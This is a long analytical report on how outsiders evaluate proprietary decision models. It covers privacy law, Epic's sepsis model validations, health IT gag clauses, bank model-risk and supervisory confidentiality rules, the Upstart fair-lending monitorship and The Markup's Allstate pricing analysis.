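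These rules have not removed the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. In Germany, EY approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) draws on auditing in other fields to warn that auditors can be compromised when the companies under review select and pay them. Copying the published audit opinion from financial auditing without the standards and inspections would probably reproduce New York's results.

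### What privacy law lets a deployer share

A deployer's duty to its customers or patients is harder to set aside, but it blocks less than people often assume.

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital use its own records to assess and improve quality without asking each patient. The hospital analyst's comparison of alerts with outcomes counts as this kind of work. But if its main purpose is to produce generalizable knowledge, it counts as research and normally needs each patient's authorization or a waiver from a review board. To grant a waiver, the board must find, among other things, that the privacy risk is minimal and that the study could not practicably be done without the waiver.

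A hospital can also share data with outside researchers after removing identifiers. The simplest method removes 18 kinds of identifiers, including all dates more specific than a year. Losing those dates could ruin a study of whether an alert came in time, unless an expert certifies another method. The hospital can also release a "limited data set", which keeps dates but not names, for research under an agreement restricting its use.

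The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act generally requires American banks and insurers to give customers notice and a chance to opt out before sharing their personal financial information with unaffiliated companies. It makes exceptions for an institution's own auditors and for people assessing its compliance with industry standards. It has no general exception for academic research, but the implementing rules don't cover aggregate figures or records stripped of personal identifiers.

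The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. It treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which an organization first collected the data, if safeguards are in place. Health and ethnicity data need a further justification, such as explicit consent or a research provision in EU or national law. This requirement makes testing for bias harder. Truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but replacing names with codes doesn't make records anonymous to an organization that holds the key.

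| Request to the deployer | Does privacy law stand in the way? |
|---|---|
| Error rates for large groups | Rarely, because the figures identify nobody |
| Error rates for a group of three patients | Possibly, because readers might work out who they are |
| Records for an auditor the deployer has hired | Usually not, with a suitable contract and safeguards |
| Records without identifiers, for an outside researcher | Often not in the US; in the EU it depends on whether anyone could identify the people |
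| Named records for an outside researcher | Often, unless there is consent, a waiver or another legal basis |

HIPAA is a poor reason for a hospital to withhold its model's overall error rate, although the vendor's contract may give it a better one. Privacy laws like HIPAA mostly permit sharing data with evaluators but don't require it. A bank, for example, can grant or refuse a university's request for anonymized records without breaking privacy law.

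Evaluators can also fail to get records because nobody accepts responsibility for providing them. The *Workday* plaintiffs asked for data about people who had applied for jobs with Workday's customers. Under Workday's contract, customers own their content, as CDF Labor Law (2026) explains. The judge ruled that Workday did not control the data and so could not be made to produce it. Some of the other organizations the plaintiffs had subpoenaed said the plaintiffs should get it from Workday. The plaintiffs had already said they didn't need the applicants' names.

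## Health care: purchased clinical models and the limits on reporting their faults

Hospitals can often measure a purchased model's errors from their own records, and privacy law rarely prevents this. The best-documented example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious.

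### What hospitals got from Epic

Epic Systems sells one of the most widely used electronic health record systems in the United States. It released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model runs inside the record software and gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The hospital decides which score sets off an alert.

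Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic shared its accuracy figures with customers but did not publish a full account of the model. When outside researchers criticized the model in 2021, Epic replied that administrators at customer hospitals could see the complete formula and its inputs. The secrecy therefore mostly affected people who weren't Epic customers, such as patients and researchers at universities without the software.

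Researchers in Colorado posted an evaluation as a preprint in 2019. The first outside validation to attract wide attention appeared in June 2021, about three years after the release.

### The 2021 validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The study compared the model's scores from before the onset of sepsis with the patients' later records. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the hospitalizations.

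Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Epic model achieved 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

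The Michigan researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, which was within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold the model flagged 33 percent of the patients who developed sepsis (its sensitivity), missing 1,709 of 2,552 cases. It correctly left 83 percent of the other patients unflagged (its specificity). In total it flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18 percent, but only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

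Part of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from the definition of sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a model can look accurate because its inputs reflect the doctor's judgment.

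Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. This objection is fair for the number of alerts, which depends on the threshold, but less convincing for the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the first version had fixed coefficients. Changing the threshold would have traded missed cases for false alarms without improving the ranking.

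### How many alerts are correct

A nurse who sees an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. The answer depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of patients who develop sepsis:

Share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At the Michigan study's rates, 660 patients in 10,000 hospitalizations (6.6 percent) would develop sepsis, and the model would flag 33 percent of them, or about 218. It would also wrongly flag 17 percent of the other 9,340 patients, or about 1,588. Of the roughly 1,806 flagged patients, 12 percent would have sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

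If the model has the same sensitivity and specificity at another hospital where the sepsis rate is 2 percent, it correctly flags 66 patients and wrongly flags 1,666, so only about 4 percent of its alerts are correct. A vendor's accurate figure from one hospital can therefore be misleading at another.

The hospital can do this calculation without the model's code. It needs the time and value of each score, the time sepsis began under a stated definition, and a threshold. It already has most of this in its own systems, though someone has to extract and check it. The remaining barriers to publishing an error rate are permission and data.

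Access to the inputs matters when a hospital wants to know why the model fails. An analyst could calculate the 12 percent without knowing that the score uses antibiotic orders, but she would struggle to explain the result or suggest a fix.

### Later tests and a revised model

Other outside tests also found that the first version performed poorly. The meta-analysis combined three studies covering 922,754 patients or encounters and calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Results varied greatly between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common.

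Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method, is trained on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. These changes address much of the published criticism, although their timing doesn't prove that the criticism caused them.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Each system had already adjusted version 2 to its own patients. To compare the versions, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

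| Test | Version | AUROC | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own, three sites | 1 | 0.76–0.83 | – |
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Epic's own, three sites | 2 | 0.83–0.86 | – |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model did better than version 1 at every site, and Epic's figures for it have proved largely accurate, but most of its alerts are still false. The site with the highest AUROC, 0.92, had a smaller share of correct alerts than a site with 0.85, because sepsis was less than a third as common at the first site.

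The results also look worse when researchers count individual scores instead of patients. A patient with a high score may keep setting off alerts every 15 minutes, long before sepsis begins or without ever developing it. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reported that version 2 of the model had an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per score.

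The 2026 study has limitations. Its automated definition of sepsis counts a case only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. Alerts can influence those orders, which could make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour when no blood count was available, which excluded 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

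The study shows that hospitals can evaluate a model together without sharing patient records, because each site ran the analysis on its own data and contributed only results. Epic's cooperation was less formal. The citation for its own version 2 figures is a February 2025 video call with two employees, which a reader can't look up. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

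### Gag clauses in health record contracts

Doctors and researchers complained about secrecy in health software well before hospitals bought many predictive models. In *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (2009), the sociologist Ross Koppel and the software designer David Kreda described two kinds of contract terms that worked together. "Hold harmless" terms shifted legal responsibility for harm to the hospital and its clinicians, even when the vendor had known about a fault. Vendors reasoned that clinicians are trained professionals who should notice when software is wrong. Confidentiality terms restricted what users could tell other hospitals about the faults they found.

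Clinicians can compensate only for faults they know about. If one hospital discovers that a screen shows the wrong dose but can't warn another, the second hospital has to discover the fault itself, possibly by harming a patient.

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the federal government, raised the same problem in *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2011) and recommended that users be free to share their experiences, including screenshots. In 2015 Politico used public records requests to obtain 11 contracts between hospitals or health systems and six large vendors, including Epic. All but one contained a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public. The vendors replied that they used the clauses to protect intellectual property and rarely invoked them. That October, Senators Bill Cassidy and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced a bill that included a ban on gag clauses.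 Congress put a similar ban in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.

### What the federal communications rule protects

The health department implemented the ban in 2020 through section 170.403 of its regulations, the communications rule that the hospital analyst would look to first. It forbids developers of certified health software to restrict communications about six subjects:

- the software's usability
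- its interoperability, or how well it exchanges data with other systems
- its security
- users' experiences with it
- the developer's business practices for exchanging health information
- how people have used the software

Some communications on these subjects are fully protected, even if they reveal trade secrets. A nurse can report an unsafe condition to a government agency, an accreditation body or a patient safety organization, which collects and studies reports of medical errors. Disclosures required by law are also fully protected. But federal law generally makes reports to patient safety organizations confidential, so a fully protected report may never reach another hospital or the public.

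Developers may restrict other communications, such as journal articles, to protect their intellectual property and the parts of the software that users don't see. They may also silence their own employees and contractors, including any auditor they have hired, and restrict discussion of unreleased test versions. But they may not use intellectual property rights to prevent fair use of copyrighted material. Users can publish screenshots, though a developer may require them to share no more than they need and not to alter the images except to resize or annotate them.

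An error rate probably counts as a user's experience, because clinicians see the scores and alerts and the outcomes come from the hospital's own patients. A vendor could argue that no ordinary user sees years of scores extracted from a database. This argument seems weak for a simple count of correct and false alerts, but stronger for an article that lists the model's inputs and coefficients.

The rule also doesn't bind hospitals as employers, so the analyst's hospital can still refuse permission because it fears bad publicity, a lawsuit or a dispute with the vendor.

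Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96 percent of hospitals use certified software. The rule therefore covers the record system at nearly every hospital, but it leaves out many of the AI products used alongside those systems. Companies with no certified product can still use gag clauses, including those that sell scan-reading models, separate sepsis detectors, or algorithms that help insurers decide what care to cover.

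### The federal model card and its removal

The right to talk about a model is more useful to people who know something about how its developer built it. Since January 2025, certified software has had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool that the software's developer supplies. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the definition of a predictive tool covers models that support decisions using relationships learned from training or example data, which includes sepsis alerts.

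Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the attributes, which include who developed and funded the tool, the patients it is meant for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs, and how the developer validated it and will monitor it. In a letter to the health department, the California Attorney General (2026) compared these attributes to a nutrition label.

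The information goes to the software's users, so an outside researcher still needs a hospital's cooperation to get it. A hospital also can't learn from the label how the tool performs on its own patients. But the label would help an evaluator choose what to test. For example, a model trained mostly on emergency patients may need a separate check on cancer wards.

The requirement to provide source attributes is about to end. In December 2025, ASTP/ONC proposed removing 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and cutting the source attributes from another. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still cuts the source attributes. Pennic (2026) adds in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will no longer have to manage the risks of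 these tools to be certified. The government published the rule on October 28, 2026, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* lists its effective date as December 28, so the requirement remains in force in early December.

The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients and that compliance costs discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some replied that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety. That reply is persuasive because a purchasing committee may reject a product after reading its model card once, even if no clinician opens the card at the bedside.

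Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. A large health system may get it, while a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, and either may receive it only under an NDA. Under the nondiscrimination rule, hospitals are expected to look for biased tools, but vendors don't have to give them this information.

The communications rule remains in force, because it is not among the developer conditions that ASTP/ONC lists as amended by the final rule. From December 28, hospitals will therefore be as free to discuss their certified software as before, but they will have less right to information about the models inside it.

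### What the FDA makes public

The FDA reviews AI products that count as medical devices, including most software that analyzes scans. It does not review many of the decision-support tools inside health records. Its public list of authorized AI devices contains well over a thousand products.

Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company can either submit a summary of its evidence for the FDA to publish or promise to send safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks in writing, with trade secrets and confidential commercial information removed. For new types of device and the highest-risk devices, the FDA writes or publishes a longer account of the evidence. It also keeps a public database of reported malfunctions and injuries.

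Federal law prevents the FDA from publishing trade secrets in an application, and the agency also withholds confidential commercial information. Source code and detailed design documents usually fall into these categories. A reader might therefore learn a scan-reading model's sensitivity but not get the test images or the model needed to check it.

The summaries can also leave out basic facts that aren't obviously secret. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), by Eric Wu and colleagues, examined the public documents for 130 AI devices. For 93 of them, the documents reported no evaluation at more than one site. An outsider can't tell whether the companies never did such tests or did them and told only the FDA.

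### Which obstacles are documented

Politico's contracts show directly that gag clauses existed, and at least one vendor tried to control publication by seeking to approve a chief medical informatics officer's screenshots. Readers can also easily verify that FDA summaries omit information. All three obstacles are documented, although the first two predate the federal rule or its enforcement.

There is weaker evidence that confidentiality has kept tests of clinical AI from the public. Most hospitals with predictive models told the government that they had checked at least some of them for accuracy, but far fewer have published results. Contracts probably explain some of this gap, but hospitals may also not want to disclose that they bought a poor model.

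No public account shows Epic trying to block the 2021 or 2026 study. The history of version 2 also suggests that gag clauses are not the main cause of delay. More than three years passed between its release and the first multicenter outside validation, about as long as version 1 had gone before the Michigan study, even though the communications rule was in force throughout. Hospitals first had to install the model and collect enough cases, and researchers needed time and money to analyze them. Surveying hospitals about why they leave their accuracy checks unpublished would give a better estimate of how much confidentiality contributes.

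## Banking and credit: supervisors may look, outsiders may not

Hospitals mostly decide for themselves how closely to check the models they buy. Banks also answer to supervisors, who can ask for the results of the banks' own checks and the records behind them. A credit score or fraud detector at a large bank may therefore get more scrutiny than a hospital's sepsis alert, but the public sees very little of that scrutiny.

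Validators, who are bank staff or consultants who did not build the model, are usually the first to check it. Government examiners may then review the validators' work.

| | What they can usually see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's validators | Scores, customers' records and repayments, and whatever the vendor supplies | What the bank and the vendor's contract allow |
| The supervisor | All of that on request, plus similar material from other banks | Formal enforcement orders, and findings that don't identify a bank |
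| The public | Enforcement orders, mortgage data, and a rejected applicant's own notice of reasons | Whatever they can work out from these |

American lenders report the applicant's race and sex and the outcome for most mortgage applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and anyone can download the data. The public files leave out credit scores, so a researcher can find a gap in approval rates but can't tell how much of it is due to differences in credit scores. No comparable public data exists for credit cards, car loans or personal loans. Rejected applicants in the US get the main reasons for the refusal. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that a trade secret claim does not automatically override a person's right to an explanation of an automated credit decision.

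### Checking a vendor's model without its code

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on banks' use of models. The agencies told banks to apply the same principles to vendor models as to their own. Banks were to require test results, a statement of the model's limitations and evidence of how the vendor had developed it. If the vendor would not disclose its code, they were to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking.

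The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The agencies accept that a bank might not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but they still describe validating vendor models as an important part of managing risk. They say sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and monitoring whether it stays accurate.

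The new guidance is less strict than this list suggests. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. Examiners can still act if poor management of a model is unsafe or breaks the law. But a bank negotiating with a secretive vendor can no longer point to SR 11-7's clearer demand for evidence, which probably weakens its bargaining position. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, although the agencies expect banks to control these tools through their general risk management. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about these tools.

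Without the code, validators can still compare a model's predictions with results, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. If a model gives 1,000 borrowers a 5 percent chance of default, about 50 of them should default. But the bank sees repayments only from people it approved. Suppose it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, the model predicts that 5 percent of them will default, and 35 do, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. The model also predicted that 30 percent of the 300 rejected applicants, or 90 people, would default. If only 45 would have, that estimate was twice as high as it should have been, and the bank won't find out unless it lends to some rejected applicants as a test or tracks how they repay other lenders. Similarly, a bank whose fraud model blocks a genuine payment may learn of the mistake only if the customer complains.

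Validators can also benchmark the model by running a second model on the same applicants and investigating cases where the results differ. This works poorly if both models were trained on the same credit bureau files, because they may produce the same errors.

A sensitivity test changes one input, such as income, and records how the score moves. The vendor has to be willing to score invented applicants, because a bank that buys finished scores can't edit a person's credit file. Changing one input at a time can also miss how machine learning models respond to combinations of inputs. A thorough test is an attempt to learn how the model works, so it may conflict with a reverse engineering ban like the one in the FICO terms.

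### Findings that a bank may not publish

When examiners review this work, their conclusions become confidential supervisory information. The eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) lists what the Federal Reserve's version of this category includes: examination reports, supervisory assessments, letters between the bank and its supervisor, and any part of a bank's own document that would reveal them. According to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations, the information remains the Federal Reserve's property even in the bank's files, and the bank generally needs written permission from the Federal Reserve's General Counsel to disclose it.

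The Federal Reserve's definition of confidential supervisory information excludes documents that a bank prepares for its own business purposes, as long as they contain no supervisory information. The rule therefore doesn't stop a bank from publishing its own validation report. The vendor's contract may forbid it, though, and a bank has little reason to publish evidence that rejected applicants could use against it. If a bank did publish a favorable validation, it would need permission to disclose that examiners had found the validation inadequate. The public usually sees neither the bank's validation nor the examiners' opinion of it.

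The rule exists mainly to protect financial stability. Depositors who learn that examiners have criticized a bank may be unable to judge how serious the problem is. If enough of them withdraw their money at once, the bank can fail even if the problem was fixable. The OCC (2026) also argues that banks would be less open with examiners, and examiners less willing to criticize banks, if either expected publication.

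These are good reasons to keep an examiner's doubts about a bank's cash reserves private. They are much weaker for a finding that a fraud model blocks too many genuine card payments, because such a finding is unlikely to start a run. Still, a blanket rule has an advantage over sorting findings by topic, because if banks could publish favorable findings on their models, customers would take silence as a sign of an unfavorable one. Supervisors can avoid that problem by publishing what they find across many banks without naming any.

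In August 2026 the OCC proposed loosening its own rule to let banks share supervisory information without prior approval in six situations, such as negotiating a merger or hiring a senior executive, subject to safeguards. It acknowledged that the current rule makes it harder for the public to hold the agency accountable. It also proposed removing a reference to criminal penalties that it believes has discouraged banks from asking for permission. The FDIC (2026) had made a similar proposal in June, covering affiliates, lawyers, auditors and other service providers.

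Either proposal could make it easier for a bank to show an examiner's criticism to the people who help it fix a model. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) lists the main recipients as affiliates, service providers and merger partners. A researcher who wants to publish fits none of these categories. Under the OCC's proposal, any disclosure outside the six situations would still need case-by-case approval.

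### The right to audit a vendor

A bank's validators could overcome some of these limits if the bank had a right to inspect the vendor, but in the United States it has to negotiate for one. The FICO terms, for instance, give customers no right to inspect the model. In their 2023 guidance on third-party relationships, the banking agencies advise banks to consider asking for audit rights and regular reports. They acknowledge that a bank may lack the bargaining power to get them, in which case it should understand the risk and consider alternatives. They also suggest that banks may do better by negotiating as a group.

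Federal supervisors have more access because the Bank Service Company Act lets them examine many of the services that outside companies perform for banks. They can share their examination reports with banks that use the supplier, but the reports are confidential supervisory information.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, leaves less to bargaining. It covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms, and sets terms for their contracts with technology suppliers. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the contract must include the following:

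- The financial firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator all have unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier. Other contract terms may not obstruct these rights.
- They may copy relevant documents on site if the documents are critical to the supplier's operations.
- The supplier must cooperate fully with inspections and audits.
- If an audit would affect the rights of the supplier's other customers, the two sides may agree on another form of assurance.

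A hosted credit or fraud model will often support a function of this kind, though each firm makes that classification itself.

A large supplier could face hundreds of separate audits under these terms, so the detailed rules allow pooled audits. Several customers of the same supplier agree on what to examine, send one team of their own auditors or an outside firm, and divide the cost. Each then uses the report for its own risk management. European financial firms in the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group audited large cloud providers this way before DORA applied. A financial firm may also use certificates and audit reports from the supplier, but for critical functions it may not rely on these alone over time.

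DORA is meant to keep financial services running through outages and cyberattacks. An auditor might confirm that a fraud model keeps working during a power cut without checking how many genuine payments it blocks. The audit right seems broad enough to cover a model's test records, but a vendor could argue that accuracy for different groups of customers is irrelevant to resilience. DORA also doesn't require anyone to publish an audit. A university researcher could take part only as a firm's appointed auditor, and would then owe that firm confidentiality.

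### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart is an American company whose AI model approves and prices personal loans for partner banks, using applicants' education as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar applicants from other schools. Upstart disputed this. Several senators and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, then questioned the company.

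The two groups and Upstart agreed to an outside review. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) appointed Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as monitor. Upstart paid the costs, up to $1.75 million, but the fee could not depend on the findings. The agreement also ruled out the attorney-client privilege that Workday later relied on. In return, the groups promised not to sue Upstart under the fair lending laws while the agreement lasted. They also agreed not to disparage any letter from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau saying it did not plan to act against Upstart over the model. If Upstart refused a recommendation and did not relent after notice, the groups could sue.

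Relman Colfax published four reports between 2021 and 2024 under the title *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*. Upstart supplied applicants' data, estimates of their race and sex, borrowers' repayment histories, and software that turns predictions into prices. Upstart did not have to hand over source code, or details of its algorithms beyond what the monitor considered reasonably necessary. The monitor could still train alternative versions of the model, which it could not have done with only black-box access.

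Relman Colfax (2021) found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90 percent of white applicants' rate, the monitor's threshold for a meaningful gap. Differences in interest rates did not meet its threshold. The comparison did not adjust for creditworthiness, and the monitor noted that the gap alone did not show a violation. Across the reviews, it found no good evidence that any single input stood in for race, national origin, sex or age, but it could not test the combinations of inputs that the model forms internally.

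Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a lender may have to replace a model that disadvantages a protected group if a less discriminatory one would meet its business needs. Relman Colfax (2022) therefore searched for alternatives and focused on two:

| | Added error, in points | Borrowers accepting loans | Investors' expected profit | Approval gap for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
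| Model 2 | 4.8 | +3.7% | −3.6% | Smaller |
| Model 4 | 15.3 | +10.5% | −12.2% | No longer meaningful by the monitor's threshold |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, which the monitor knew was untrue. The monitor treated up to 10 added points of error as comparable performance, because the existing model's accuracy was uncertain by about that much. Model 2 passed this test and predicted defaults as well as the existing model did. The monitor would probably have recommended it, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended its own method for future versions instead.

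Upstart accepted nearly all of the recommendations, including the 90 percent threshold, but not the 10-point allowance. It wanted to measure the difference in accuracy between two models directly, along with the uncertainty in that difference. This objection is statistically reasonable. When two models are tested on the same borrowers, the same chance variation affects both results, so a test can detect a small difference even when each model's accuracy is uncertain. The monitor replied that a detectable difference may be too small to matter to the business. In one of its tests, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period as the training data but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. That result is suggestive at best, because the monitor had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

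Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, never resolved this disagreement. Relman Colfax (2024) warned that if an alternative model has to match the existing one exactly, lenders will rarely if ever adopt one, and elaborate testing could become "window-dressing." Upstart replied that its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this claim.

The monitor had the final say on the wording of its reports, so Upstart could not block one. But the agreement barred the monitor from publishing Upstart's specific results on any test, or any commercially sensitive information. This restriction works much like a redaction right, which lets a company remove certain kinds of information from a report without stopping its publication. Readers know that the approval ratio was below 0.90 but not whether it was 0.89 or 0.60. The case for keeping the exact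 ratio secret was weak, as it is for an error rate. Still, Upstart might not have signed without that protection, and the monitor suspected that many other companies would have refused to share as much. The measures protecting Upstart's data also made the testing much slower and more laborious than a company's internal review.

In its last report, the monitor asked regulators to explain how lenders should judge less discriminatory alternatives. Instead, in July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The monitor had cited that guidance to support its approach.

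## Insurance: confidential filings and outside data vendors

In American banking, examiners' opinions of a model are confidential supervisory information. State insurance regulation is more open in one respect, because most states require companies to file their car and home insurance rates, and many of these filings are public. An outsider can therefore sometimes study an insurer's pricing without its permission. But the public part of a filing often leaves out the model, especially if an outside vendor built it.

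### From the vendor to the public record

Suppose a data vendor uses credit records to score how likely drivers are to make a claim. A car insurer buys the scores, sorts its customers into ten bands and gives each band a price multiplier. It then files a rating manual that lists its base rates and multipliers, along with actuarial evidence for them. If the base rate is $500 and the multiplier for band 8 is 1.3, a driver in that band pays $650 before other adjustments. Anyone with the manual can check this sum, but they can't tell why a particular driver is in band 8 without the vendor's formula.

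The regulator may receive the formula in the insurer's filing or directly from the vendor. If the vendor sends it directly, the insurer may never see it. Michael McKenney, a Pennsylvania regulator, made this point at a meeting of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), to which all the state regulators belong. He said his state had 7,000 property and casualty rate filings, and that insurers did not know the details of vendors' datasets and models (NAIC, *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes*, 2026).

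To keep a document out of public view, the insurer or vendor usually marks it as a trade secret when filing it. The regulator can still read it, but it doesn't appear in the public database. Florida's insurance code requires a sworn statement supporting the claim. If someone requests the document, the company has 30 days to ask a court to block its release. Other states protect whole categories of documents. Many based their insurance credit scoring laws on a model act from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, which requires insurers to file their scoring models but treats those filings as trade secrets, so nobody has to show that a particular formula deserves protection.

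California takes the opposite approach. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, opens the information in rate filings to public inspection and lets consumers challenge proposed rates. In 2004 the state's Supreme Court ruled against State Farm, which had claimed trade secret protection for data it had given the insurance commissioner. However, this openness helps an evaluator only if the regulator asked for useful data.

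### The Allstate filing in Maryland

In 2013 Allstate asked Maryland to approve new car insurance rates. Under its new risk model, more than half of its customers there were paying too much and most of the others too little. Allstate did not want to move everyone to the new prices at once, because large increases might drive customers away. It proposed adjusting each customer's price by a personal factor based partly on "retention models," which predict how likely a customer is to stay after a price change. Most states forbid insurers to charge different prices to people who carry the same risk.

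Maryland's regulators asked for more information, and in 2014 Allstate sent them a table covering 92,792 policyholders. For each policyholder, it listed the current price, the price calculated by the new risk model and the price Allstate proposed to charge. It also listed the location, the oldest driver's sex and date of birth, and the number of years with the previous insurer. The table went into the state's public database, where The Markup and the product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports found it after examining hundreds of filings.

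The Markup's analysts never had the retention models, but they didn't need them because the table contained both the proposed prices and the indicated prices, which were Allstate's own estimates of the right prices. *How We Analyzed Allstate's Car Insurance Algorithm* (2020) describes the method. The analysts first used linear regression to predict each proposed price from the current and indicated prices. The regression fitted most customers closely but failed for one cluster, whose prices would have risen by more than 9.5 percent. The analysts then divided the customers into three groups.

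| Proposed change | Share of customers | How it compared with the risk model |
|---|---|---|
| No change, or a cut of up to 0.5% | 52.5% | Typical cut of $1.92, when the model indicated $150 |
| Increase of up to 5% | 45.5% | The model typically indicated 21.8% |
| Increase of 9.5–20% | 2.0% | All were already paying at least $1,883.97 for six months |

Next they trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, on 80 percent of the policies and tested it on the rest. It put 99.69 percent of the test policies in the correct group. That figure is less impressive than it looks, since the indicated price alone shows whether a customer's price should rise or fall. Better evidence of the tree's accuracy is that it found 356 of the 366 large increases in the test set, with only seven false alarms. The tree showed that the algorithm, despite its dozens of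 inputs, behaved much like a simple rule, under which customers generally got a large increase if they were already paying more than $1,883.97 and the risk model indicated a rise of at least $381.

The Markup's *Suckers List* (2020) compares two 42-year-old women in Baltimore County. Under the risk model, each should have paid about $1,166 more. The woman paying $3,611 would instead have paid $706 more, and the woman paying $1,885 would have paid $86 more.

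The title is somewhat unfair to Allstate in cases like these. Even the woman with the larger increase would have paid less than the risk model indicated, although the plan clearly treated the two unequally. The stronger evidence of overcharging comes from the customers who were due a cut, who would have lost more than $10.5 million in discounts in the first six months. Drivers aged 63 and over were especially likely to be among them. The analysts also found that people in ZIP codes where more than 75 percent of residents were "nonwhite" were overrepresented among those facing large increases, but the table did not record customers' own race.

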